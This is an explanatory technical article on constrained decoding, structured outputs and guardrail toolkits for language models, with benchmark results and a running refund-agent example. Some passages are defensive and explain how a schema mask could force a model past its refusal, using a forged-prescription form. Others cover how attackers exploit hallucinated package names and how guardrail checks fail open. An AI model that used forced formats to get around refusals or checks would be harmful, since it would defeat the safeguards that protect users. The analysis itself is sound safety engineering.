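Ten MCMC steps were enough to help in a practical test. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used the outputs as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many varied inputs. The fuzzer reached 28.3 percent of SQLite's code branches with masked outputs and 33.7 percent with outputs from the best MCMC variant.

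Sequential Monte Carlo extends several partial outputs in parallel and periodically replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. Princis et al. (2025) note in *TreeCoder* that this suits the parallel hardware of GPUs but uses more memory.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a method that reduces the computation needed for exact sampling. CARS generates without a mask at first. After each attempt, it uses the grammar to find every invalid token that could have followed any prefix of the text, and subtracts the probability of those continuations from later draws. In the example with a and b, it can fail only once, because after the first failure it has ruled out every invalid continuation of a.

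They tested the methods on 1,034 questions that a model had to turn into database queries, again with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Correct queries | Generations per query |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step mask | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| MCMC | 56.9% | 10 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 56.7% | 10 |

Plain masking lowered accuracy by about five points here, and CARS recovered them using 11 percent more generations. The rule was easy to satisfy, since almost half of the unmasked outputs already did so. CARS is much less efficient when invalid outputs rarely begin the same way, because each failure then rules out very little. On one set of SQLite test files, Parys and colleagues could not get 100 valid outputs from either of their Qwen models in 2,000 attempts with any exact method.

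GUARD moves much of the cost into training. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call the ideal distribution the gold distribution and prove that, in general, no model that writes one token at a time can match it. Further training makes violations rarer but never reduces their probability to exactly zero. GUARD therefore combines two stages:

1. Train a copy of the model, called the proposal, to approximate the gold distribution.
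2. Generate from the proposal without a mask, and discard outputs until one passes the check.

The second stage provides the guarantee, and the first keeps the number of discarded outputs low. Kim and colleagues relate the two in an equation:

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log AR

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. In the equation KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) + log(1/AR), g is the gold distribution, a′ is the proposal, g′ is the distribution of released outputs, and AR is the share of the proposal's outputs that pass the check. Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that brings the proposal closer to the gold distribution limits both the remaining distortion, KL(g‖g′), and the number of wasted generations, which log(1/AR) reflects.

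In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had to include the word "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens. The original model did so once in every 435 attempts, and the trained proposal did so in 41.6 percent of attempts. Training used 800,000 sampled texts. Counting generations alone, the proposal makes up for these after about 1,850 released outputs. Asking for the word in the prompt also made it common, but the word then clustered near the start and the texts became more alike.

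In a second experiment, stories that opened sadly had to end happily. No grammar can define a happy ending, so Kim and colleagues used a classifier's score as the check, and the share of stories that passed rose from 0.5 to 30.6 percent. The guarantee therefore covers only the score, which may not match how the story actually ends.

*GrammarRL* (2026) also trains the model, but it keeps the mask and needs only one generation per output. A frozen copy of the model scores each training output by how likely the output is given the input, and by how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the method raised accuracy by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding with a mask. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat sampling methods that used ten times as many generations. The training is designed to produce good outputs, so it isn't guaranteed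 to preserve the original model's distribution.

### The dispute over reasoning

Most developers care more about whether the answers are right than about the distribution. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues argued that format rules make answers worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports the losses they found on reasoning tasks as 10 to 30 percent and gives a likely mechanism: a mask can force the model to fill in the answer field before it has worked through the problem.

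A published reply objected that the prompts for free and structured answers were not equivalent, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the format. Nguyen and colleagues later found further faults in the study's prompts. Two prompts for a puzzle about people swapping objects told the model to pick one of "four choices" and then listed seven. Some worked examples for that puzzle came from an unrelated task. The instructions for laying out an answer also varied between tasks, although they were supposed to stay the same.

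These faults weaken the 2024 figures, but they don't show that format rules are harmless. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two possible causes by giving models the same questions under three conditions: a free answer, a prompt that asks for a format, and the same prompt with a mask. They tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the mathematics schema put a reasoning field before the answer.

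Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6 but raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Most of the loss therefore occurs before any mask applies, and a better sampling method could recover only the smaller part. Lee and colleagues attribute the larger part to answer length. Structured answers were typically 162 tokens shorter than free ones, and correct answers most often became wrong where the length had changed most.

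The loss is real for these models, but the mask causes less of it than people assumed in the 2024 debate. The mask's share of the loss may not be the same for every rule. In Parys and colleagues' database test, masking alone lowered the score by five points, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to code and function calls, where the grammar is part of what makes an answer correct.

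### Which models and schemas show a loss

The largest reported losses come from very small models, the kind that run on a phone or laptop. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each on 1,000 short problems. The schema had room only for an answer. Compared with a prompt that merely asked for JSON, the mask raised valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent and lowered correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent.

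The difference is much smaller for a program that uses the output. Many of the correct answers in the unmasked run were in malformed JSON, so only 12.0 percent of its outputs were both correct and usable, compared with 11.0 percent with the mask. The mask mainly changed the kind of failure. Outputs that were valid but wrong, which a parser cannot catch, rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent.

The loss of accuracy depended on the model and the task. Accuracy on two-step arithmetic fell from 32.2 to 5.3 percent, while accuracy on simple true-or-false logic fell by only 3.5 points. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the mask because it had written so much malformed JSON without it. A fourth model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, still lost 15.3 points.

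In Ray's most striking result, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries using a tool call. Every output was valid with or without the mask, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5 percent with only a prompt to 48.0 percent with the mask. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Something besides the schema must have contributed to this drop. If a model's unmasked outputs are always valid, a mask for the same schema allows every token the model would write, so it changes nothing. In the masked run, the software may have accepted only one order of fields or one style of spacing, for example. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different system ran the same constrained task, which supports this explanation. The result is better evidence for testing the whole system than for the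 claim that masking generally makes answers worse.

Among models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, size is a poor predictor of the combined loss from prompt and mask. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this loss averaged 8.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 8.0 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and 2.3 for Olmo 3.1, which also has 32 billion parameters.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed little or no loss with JSON. But when a mask required XML, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. The older GPT-5 nano did not fail this way, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output covered mainly JSON.

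Large schemas cause a different problem. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on copying data from 35 PDF documents into JSON, using schemas with 12 to 369 fields. The models first received each schema in the prompt, then through the provider's structured-output mode, which applies a mask. Valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 attempts to 77.

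Most of this fall comes from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected, although it had yielded 26 valid outputs when it was only included in the prompt. Without the résumés, the total falls from 81 to 77. The 369-field schema for company financial reports produced no valid output in either mode.

Masking raised accuracy on some types of document and lowered it on others. On research papers, where long citation lists had caused the GPT models to fail, GPT-5.2 rose from 6.2 to 51.0 percent of fields correct and GPT-5 from 0 to 32.3 percent. On credit agreements, GPT-5 fell from 86.9 to 70.0 percent. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document. However, the drop is 22 of 130 fields, and an invalid output counts as wrong in all 13 of its fields, so two invalid outputs among the ten documents would be enough to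 cause it.

### Reasoning before the mask applies

Several methods avoid early commitment to an answer by letting the model reason first. The simplest uses two calls, one to answer without format constraints and one to convert that answer into the required format. The second call needs a mask to guarantee the format. In Lee and colleagues' tests of the six open-weight models, the two-call method raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single structured answer. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2. Turning on the models' hidden reasoning raised accuracy more, by 9.2 points, but lowered it in 11 comparisons.

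In-Writing, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, produces the reasoning and the formatted answer in a single call by applying the mask only after a trigger appears. If the trigger is an opening brace, the mask can cut the reasoning short, because a brace can appear in the middle of a calculation. On school mathematics problems, using the brace lowered accuracy by more than 30 percent compared with waiting for the end-of-text token. With the end-of-text trigger, the formatted answer added only 5 to 20 tokens.

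On those problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 48.9 percent with a mask from the first token and 77.9 percent with In-Writing. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the figures were 84.2 and 86.9 percent, so the benefit again depends on the model. In-Writing also beat unmasked answers, which scored 66.2 percent with Llama 3. The reasoning text was identical in both cases, so this gain came from the mask making the final answer easier to extract. In one example, the mask turned a correct conclusion, the name "Helga", into the required letter A.

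CRANE, an earlier method, switches the mask on and off during reasoning, so formulas must follow a grammar but the text around them doesn't have to. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, this grammar prevented models from using a rounding function that some problems needed, and In-Writing outperformed CRANE by up to 32 percent.

A schema can also include a field for reasoning. In a small test of four models, Ray found that 26.8 percent of answers were correct when the schema had only an answer field. Adding an explanation field raised this to 36.5 percent, and letting the models reason freely before formatting the answer raised it to 40.7 percent.

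The refund call puts the action and the amount before the note, so a mask that applies from the first token makes the model choose both before it writes any explanation. Letting the model reason in free text before the call would fix this without weakening Rules 1 and 2. It would also let the model choose "escalate" before the mask on the amount leaves a smaller refund as its only option.

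## What a valid format does and does not guarantee

Zhang and colleagues write that if the engine that computes the masks is exact, any completed output belongs to the grammar's language by construction. They add that this does not guarantee that the output will finish or that its content will be correct.

### What "exact" means

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) divides exactness into soundness and completeness. An unfinished output is viable if further tokens could turn it into a string the grammar allows. An engine is sound if every token it allows keeps a viable output viable, and complete if it allows every such token. An exact engine also allows the end-of-text token when, and only when, the output so far is already a full string the grammar allows.

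The guarantee follows by induction. The empty output is viable as long as the model can write at least one valid string. Each allowed token keeps the output viable, and the model can stop only when the output is valid.

This argument does not depend on completeness. If a faulty engine blocked the word "escalate" in the refund call, every call would still satisfy Rule 1, but the agent could no longer hand a case to a person.

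Bhat and colleagues proved both properties for GreatGramma in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof that covers a whole masking algorithm. While working on the proof, they found that the published version could accept the end-of-text token in the middle of an unfinished symbol. They fixed this bug, and the proof covers the corrected algorithm.

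The proof assumes that every character is also a token in the vocabulary and that the grammar has a separator, such as a newline, that can go between any two symbols without changing the meaning. Python and YAML may not meet the second condition, because their whitespace affects meaning.

### Engines that enforce the wrong language

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested five engines on Java, Go and SQL code and on JSON schemas. Most engines handled more than 99 percent of the samples correctly. XGrammar, which had failed on Park and colleagues' Java and Go grammars in 2025, scored 99.7 percent on Java and 100 percent on Go. Formatron scored about 67 percent on SQL because it rejected column aliases, the names a query gives to its results, and it hung on Go and the JSON schemas. LLGuidance stopped on Go with an error that the parser was too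 complex.

All of the new engine's errors in that study came from the lexer it reuses from GreatGramma. For example, some tokenizers split one Unicode character across several tokens, which breaks the first assumption in Bhat and colleagues' proof.

All of the code samples were valid, so on code the test could only detect engines that block too much. In *DConstrain*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, blocking too little, in the translation of schemas into grammars. They used 305 schemas that their own compiler had rejected. These schemas use `oneOf`, which requires the data to match exactly one of several descriptions, or `allOf`, which requires it to match all of them.

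XGrammar produced a grammar for 298 of the 305 schemas. For 124 of those, a search found complete JSON text that the grammar accepts but the schema forbids. One schema lists "integer" and "number" among its `oneOf` alternatives, exactly one of which must match. XGrammar accepts the value 0, which matches both. Another schema requires an object, but XGrammar accepts a bare 0.

The sample includes only schemas that their compiler had rejected over these two keywords, so 124 out of 298 is not a general error rate. The count of 124 is also a minimum, because the search was limited. They tested which texts the grammars accept, but a model might rarely write the invalid ones.

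In such a case, the mask can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong rule, without any warning to the developer. Cao and colleagues' compiler refuses 18.6 percent of the schemas in JSONSchemaBench, which is inconvenient, but after a refusal the developer at least knows that nothing is enforcing the rule.

*STAGE* (2026), which trains a small model to turn text into JSON, points to the same kind of problem. XGrammar compiled only 798 of the paper's 851 test schemas in one run, and adding the XGrammar mask to the trained model lowered schema validity by four points. An exact mask cannot make completed outputs less valid, so the drop must come from schemas that failed to compile, outputs that hit the length limit, or inexact grammars.

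### What the vendors' schemas leave out

A developer who uses a closed model cannot inspect the engine, and *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that how strictly a schema is enforced varies by vendor and version. Enforcement of Rule 2, the 100-dollar cap, may therefore vary too.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists `maximum` as a supported keyword, except for fine-tuned models, so a developer can write a numerical cap into the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numerical limits, string-length limits and recursive schemas as unsupported. Both APIs return an error when a schema uses an unsupported keyword.

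Most of Anthropic's software libraries avoid that error by deleting the keyword from the schema before they send it. They add the keyword's content to the field's description, where it acts as prompt text. Some library functions then validate the response against the original schema, so Rule 2 is checked before release. Others, including one for raw schemas in TypeScript, don't do this, so Rule 2 is only an instruction that the model will probably follow.

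The developer can restore the stronger guarantee by listing the permitted values. One of Anthropic's examples lists the numbers from 1 to 10 for a passenger count. A list from 1 to 100 would restrict whole-dollar refunds in the same way. For Rule 3, the application could send a list that ends at the customer's payment. Anthropic has to compile each new schema, but it keeps the result for 24 hours after the last use. With a cap of 100 dollars, there are only 100 possible lists.

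When a schema limits a value to a list of words, Anthropic does not guarantee that the output will match the list's capitalization. For example, a list that contains "Conversation topic 3" may yield "Conversation Topic 3", and the response still completes normally with no error. This happens in strict tool calls too, although Anthropic promises elsewhere that their inputs strictly follow the schema. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare values.

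Anthropic also allows at most 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters per request, and it stops compilation after 180 seconds. An agent with hundreds of tools must therefore leave most of them without a mask. Anthropic recommends reserving strict mode for the tools where a violation would cause real problems.

### Outputs that stop too early or never stop

An output that reaches its token limit may break off in the middle of a field. OpenAI marks such responses with the status "incomplete" and Anthropic with the stop reason "max_tokens". The application has to check for this marker before it uses the text.

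Truncated JSON usually fails to parse, which is a safe failure. The risk is greater if a program acts on fields as they arrive, as OpenAI's streaming mode allows. If the kettle call is streaming a refund of 60 dollars, for example, the amount may briefly appear as 6.

Generation can also continue without ever reaching a valid end. JSON permits any amount of whitespace between symbols, so the output can still become valid JSON after another space, and a sound mask allows it. OpenAI warns that in its older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt never tells it to write JSON. OpenAI's API therefore returns an error when the word "JSON" does not appear in the context.

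A grammar can rule out endless output if all of its strings have a maximum length. The pattern for Rule 2 allows at most four characters, including the comma. The note in the refund call has no maximum length, and Anthropic's grammars don't support `maxLength`.

### Refusals and other ways to decline

Vendors deliberately let an output break the schema only when the model refuses a request. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) that the feature would follow the company's existing safety policies and still allow the model to refuse an unsafe request.

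Without that exception, masking could override a refusal. Suppose a user asks for a forged prescription, and the schema has fields for a drug, a dose and a doctor's name. The model gives a probability of .95 to the first word of a refusal and .05 to an opening brace. A mask that allowed only the brace would raise the brace's probability to 1. Every completed output would then be a filled-in prescription form, and the model's training to refuse would have little effect unless the model wrote nonsense in the fields.

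Programs have to check for refusals because APIs do not return them as errors. OpenAI puts them in a separate field. Anthropic sets the stop reason to "refusal" but returns the success code, 200, and charges for the tokens. A program that checks only the success code will try to read the refusal as data.

Anthropic's models may also refuse a schema with a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning. The company suggests asking for a short explanation instead. Its grammars do not constrain the model's separate thinking, so the model can still reason freely before it answers.

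Many requests are harmless but do not fit the schema. If a customer asks the refund agent about opening hours, and the only permitted actions are "refund" and "store_credit", every valid call issues a refund or store credit. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values if the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence in such cases.

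The schema must allow that answer. In the refund call, "escalate" serves this purpose, but the amount also needs an empty option. OpenAI requires every field to be present, so the developer would let the amount be either a number or `null`.

### OrderBench: valid orders that should not be placed

A way to decline helps only if the model uses it. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) introduces OrderBench, a test of restaurant ordering that gives the model two ways to decline. The model reads a customer's request and writes an order whose status is "accepted", "needs_clarification" or "rejected_safety". The menu lists seven items with their sizes, permitted changes, allergens and dietary labels.

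The 300 requests are split evenly across ten categories. Some are simple orders, and others involve negations, allergies, diets, things the restaurant doesn't sell, or changes that apply to only one of several dishes. Li wrote the correct answers using fixed rules, without a model.

Four open models answered every request twice, which makes 2,400 calls. The prompt contained the schema both times, but only the second run used the provider's strict schema mode. Li then measured three things:

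- Schema validity is the share of outputs that match the schema.
- Semantic success requires the right status, the exact items and changes, and an exact record of the customer's allergies and diet.
- Unsafe acceptance means that the model accepted an order that conflicts with an allergy or diet, or that includes an item or change the restaurant does not offer.

The table gives each result as a percentage, first with the prompt alone and then in schema mode.

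| Model | Schema validity | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 → 100 | 83.0 → 81.3 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 → 100 | 31.3 → 30.7 | 15.0 → 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 → 100 | 31.7 → 36.0 | 13.3 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7 → 100 | 0.0 → 2.0 | 45.0 → 41.7 |

Schema mode made every output valid, but it did not make most of the orders right. Qwen3-30B accepted an order for fries with cheese sauce from a customer who had just ruled out dairy. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, it ordered avocado in both. Gemma-2-2B accepted an order for satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy.

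Gemma's rate of 41.7 percent understates the problem, because all of the unsafe acceptances came from five of the ten categories. Gemma accepted an unsafe order for 125 of the 150 requests in those five categories, or 83 percent.

Schema mode reduced the number of unsafe orders accepted by the two smaller models, from 40 to 25 for Llama and from 135 to 125 for Gemma. Li found both changes statistically significant. The changes for the two larger models could easily be chance. Li does not explain why a format rule helped. Schema mode also raised Llama's success rate on requests with a negation from 20 to 63 percent, but lowered it on dietary conflicts from 97 to 77 percent.

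Semantic success is a strict standard, since leaving out a default size counts as a failure. Qwen3-30B met it on only 40 percent of the simplest orders. GPT-OSS 120B chose the right status in 98.7 percent of cases, so most of its failures were in the details of the order. Its unsafe acceptance rate of zero is encouraging but is based on those 150 relevant requests. A model that accepts 2 percent of such orders would still have about a 5 percent chance of accepting none of the 150.

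Li tested synthetic, single-turn requests with one prompt and one provider. The models are small or mid-sized by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a leading model would make these mistakes. The benchmark does show that a model's output can be almost always valid and still almost never correct. Li concludes that an application should check each order against the menu and safety policy, and place nothing when the check fails.

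### Which errors a mask can repair

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) separated errors of form from errors of meaning in five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model performed 14 tasks under three conditions: without a mask, with Outlines and with XGrammar. The share of outputs that matched the schema ranged from 78.6 to 100 percent across models without a mask, and was 100 percent for every model with either engine.

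The mask also corrected some wrong answers. Two models extracted the right prices from a receipt but wrote them as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required a number. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were correct.

Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 made only the search call, with or without a mask. The output was valid because the schema required only one call. A stricter schema could have required two, although Anthropic's mode supports only 0 or 1 as a minimum list length.

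With XGrammar, the 1-billion-parameter Llama made both calls and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", a result Chavan calls a hollow rescue.

Chavan concludes that the remaining gap in meaning depends on model size. The evidence is thin, with only one run of 14 tasks for each combination of model and engine. Qwen3's average accuracy with XGrammar was .943, and the missing email call accounts for the whole shortfall, because a score of .2 on one of 14 tasks lowers the average by .057. The distinction between notation errors and missing steps is more useful than the trend with model size. A mask can correct the notation when the model has the right content, but it cannot supply a step the model would leave out.

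### The wording of a schema is an instruction

A schema also influences which of the permitted values the model chooses. The mask makes the model write each field's name before its value, so the model predicts the value from text that includes the name. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) measured this effect by changing a single field name from the neutral "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

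Everything else stayed the same, including the prompt, the number and order of fields, and the engine. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the longer name raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 81.27 to 89.08 percent but lowered that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 60.50 to 48.45 percent. When Le also put the longer name in the prompt's copy of the schema, the Llama model reached 68.46 percent.

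The name helped five of the seven models on GSM8K and hurt two. On a harder set of problems, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, but the score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 41.8 to 24.0 percent. Le's results don't support recommending any particular wording, but they show that developers should test a renamed field as they would a changed prompt, even though renaming it doesn't change the permitted structure.

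In the refund call, a field called "full_refund_amount" might lead to larger refunds than one called "amount", and all of them could still satisfy Rule 2. A schema instructs the model as well as restricting it, so whoever writes the schema must be as trustworthy as whoever writes the system prompt.

### When a format guarantee is also a safety guarantee

A format guarantee is enough to make actions safe if a developer can tell from an action's text alone whether it is unsafe, and can leave every unsafe action out of the grammar. The model then cannot request an unsafe action, however persuasive a malicious user is, and even if the model has misunderstood its task.

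The tool list in strict mode is a common example. Anthropic guarantees that the tool name in a call comes from the developer's list, so an agent without a tool for deleting accounts cannot produce a valid call to one. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea within a single command. Their software reads a command-line tool's description of itself and its current state, and allows only the actions that the tool supports. A developer could also remove dangerous actions from that list.

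In database tests where the grammar allowed a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write any identifier as a column name, all 90 of its queries named a column that did not exist. A mask that allows only real column names prevents this error.

An invented column name makes a query fail, but an invented software package name can also create a security risk. Zhang and colleagues note that models invent the same package names often enough for attackers to exploit them. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these names and wait for an agent to install it. A grammar that lists only approved packages prevents this attack, provided that those packages are safe.

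The same reasoning divides OrderBench's unsafe orders into two groups. Of the 193 in schema mode, 111 came from requests for items or changes that the restaurant does not offer. A schema that listed the permitted changes for each dish would prevent the model from ordering a burger with pineapple, but the model might then order the burger without it instead of asking the customer. The other 82 came from the allergy and diet categories. Satay noodles are a valid order for most people, so a fixed grammar cannot exclude them for some customers without excluding them for everyone.

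For refunds, a developer could replace the free-text note with a fixed list of reasons, such as "arrived damaged" and "never arrived", so that the model has nowhere to write a neighbor's name. The format would then guarantee Rules 1, 2 and 4, and also Rule 3 if the application builds the list of amounts from a correct payment record. However, the file would no longer mention the photo. The agent could still refund a kettle that works, but a single call could cost the company no more than 60 dollars.

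This protection works only if the grammar constrains every way the agent can act. The mask applies to one call at a time, so it does not stop an agent from issuing the same permitted refund twice. A tool that executes free text, such as a command shell, would let the agent perform any action the developer had left out elsewhere in the grammar.

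## Checking and repairing finished outputs

If the note in a refund call is free text, a grammar cannot keep private details about a neighbor out of it. A validator can check for such details, and it also works with closed models because it needs only the finished text. How well it protects against such leaks depends on how often it is wrong and what the application does when it rejects an output.

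### A refund call in Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python library. The developer lists the fields the output should have, for example with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types and limits. The developer then attaches validators to the fields. When the application runs, Guardrails AI parses the model's text into those fields, runs the validators and takes an action for each failure.

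A validator for Rule 3, which limits the refund to what the customer paid, could look like this:

```python
class RefundWithinPayment(Validator):
    def validate(self, value, metadata):
        paid = metadata["amount_paid"]
        if value > paid:
            return FailResult(
                error_message=f"Refund of {value} exceeds payment of {paid}.",
                fix_value=paid,
            )
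        return PassResult()
```

The application looks up the payment and passes it to the validator as metadata. If the model requests 90 dollars for the 60-dollar kettle, the validator returns a failure, an error message and a suggested replacement of 60. The developer chooses in advance what happens next. The table applies the main options in Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* to this call.

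| Action | What the library does with the 90-dollar refund | Closed or open? |
|---|---|---|
| exception | Raises an error | Closed, unless the application catches the error and uses the raw text anyway |
| refrain | Returns an empty value instead of the output | Closed |
| filter | Removes the amount and returns the rest of the call | Closed for the amount only |
| fix | Changes the amount to 60 and returns the call | Releases an edited call, which is only as safe as the replacement |
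| reask | Calls the model again with the error message in the prompt | Closed if the application releases nothing when the attempts run out |
| fix_reask | Changes the amount to 60, validates again, and calls the model again if that fails | Same as reask |
| noop | Logs the failure and returns the 90-dollar call | Open |

A developer can also write a custom function to handle failures. For complex applications, Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions over fixes and reasks, because the program can then respond differently to each type of error. The refund application could refer a case to a person if the amount is excessive and try again if the call is badly formed.

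All of these actions assume that the validator ran. The software also needs a rule for when it can't run, for example because the payment database is down. By default, Mend's guardrail library lets the request continue when a check fails to run. Its documentation calls this setting "fail-safe", although it is fail-open. To make the system fail closed, a developer has to turn on a strict mode that raises an error.

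A validator also gives attackers another piece of software to target. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI on PyPI, the public index that Python developers install packages from. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours. The entry advises anyone who installed it to replace every credential accessible from their machine.

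### Code validators and model validators

The validator for Rule 3 always compares its two numbers correctly, but the comparison can still fail to express the rule the company intended. For example, the validator accepts a refund of minus 500 dollars.

Guardrails AI's own teaching example has similar gaps. It searches a text for two swear words, one of which is "damn", and rejects "damn you!". The search is case-sensitive, so "Damn you!" passes, and it matches strings of letters instead of whole words, so "damnation" fails. The sample code also deletes the swear words before it composes the error message, so a reask would quote the harmless remainder, "you!", as the toxic text. Such mistakes are at least repeatable, so once a developer has found one with a test and corrected it, it stays corrected.

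A model-based validator asks a neural network a question, such as whether a note reveals anything private about someone other than the customer. The network may be a general language model with a suitable prompt or a dedicated guard model such as Llama Guard. It can check meaning, which a word search cannot, but some of its answers are wrong, and nobody can predict which ones.

If the validator is a model, the company can promise only a rate of violations, and only after someone has certified the model's miss rate on labeled examples. It makes sense to use code for every part of a rule that code can express. For instance, the menu lookup that Li recommends after OrderBench needs no model.

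### A conversation in NeMo Guardrails

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) introduced NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that sits between the user and the model throughout a conversation. It lets developers add "programmable rails", which are rules they can write and change without retraining the model.

Suppose a customer writes, "My kettle arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?" In the design that NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes, five types of rail can act on this request:

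- Input rails inspect the message and allow, alter or reject it before the main model sees it.
- Dialog rails decide what the system should do next, such as ask for a photo or call a tool.
- Retrieval rails filter documents, such as the returns policy, before they enter the prompt.
- Execution rails check what goes into a tool and what comes out of it.
- Output rails inspect the reply and allow, edit or block it.

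Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. Dialog rails are what sets the toolkit apart from a collection of filters. Developers script them in Colang, a small language for describing how conversations should proceed. A script for refunds could include this flow:

```text
define flow refund request
  user ask for refund
  $allowed = execute check_refund_limit
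  if not $allowed
    bot explain refund limit
  else
    execute issue_refund
    bot confirm refund
```

The phrase "ask for refund" is a canonical form, a short standard description of what a message means. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes how the software produces this form and then a reply. The software first finds the five stored developer examples most similar to the customer's message and includes them in a prompt for a model to write the canonical form. If a flow matches that form, the software follows it. Otherwise, it finds the five most relevant flows and prompts the model to predict the next step from them. When the next step is a reply, the software fetches any relevant documents and prompts the model to write the text.

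| Step | Done by ordinary code | Done by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Check the message | Carries out the verdict | Gives the verdict, in the default self-check |
| Identify the intent | Finds similar examples | Writes the canonical form |
| Choose the next step | Follows a matching flow | Chooses only if no flow matches |
| Run an action | Runs the developer's Python function | Only if that function calls one |
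| Write the reply | Finds documents and sample replies | Writes the text |
| Check the reply | Carries out the verdict | Gives the verdict, in the default self-check |

Once the refund flow has started, code fixes the order of its steps, and `check_refund_limit` can be an exact comparison. But the flow starts only if the model describes the message as "ask for refund". Rebedea and colleagues point out that the model writes canonical forms freely instead of choosing from a closed list. If it writes "complain about damaged goods" and no flow matches, the model also chooses the next step, which may be an action. A developer should therefore put the refund limit inside `issue_refund`, or in an execution rail that covers every call to it.

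An exact comparison in a Colang script can also hide a model's judgment. In one of NVIDIA's samples, the flow runs a fact-checking action on the reply and, if the score is below 0.5, replaces the reply with a message that the answer is unknown. The code always compares the score correctly, but in the 2023 toolkit the fact check was a yes-or-no question to a language model, so the flow's choice of branch was only as reliable as that model.

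NVIDIA still develops the toolkit. Version 0.21.0 introduced IORails, an optional engine that runs input and output rails in parallel, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* lists Colang 2.0 as still in beta.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 describe several fixes for faults that could let unchecked text through. IORails now distinguishes a deliberate block from a check that broke down, and its output rails fail closed if a check breaks down while the reply is streaming to the user. When a safety model's answer is unreadable, the software now reports an error, whereas it previously counted the reply as safe. The server also returns an error if it cannot run the requested checks on a message, where it used to return a pass without warning. Logs from older versions may therefore show passes for checks that never ran.

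### How often model-based checks are wrong

A model-based check can miss a violation or reject something harmless. Rebedea and colleagues measured both kinds of error with models that are now obsolete. GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93 percent of harmful requests without rails and close to 99 percent with input and output rails together, but with both rails it also blocked 2 percent of helpful requests. The fact-checking rail was correct about 80 percent of the time.

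The hallucination rail built by Rebedea and colleagues samples several answers to one question and asks a model whether they agree, on the theory that invented facts vary from one answer to the next. On 20 questions with false premises, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to answer or warned of a possible error 65 percent of the time on its own and 95 percent of the time with the rail, a difference of six questions. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to use their toolkit as the only protection if they could avoid it.

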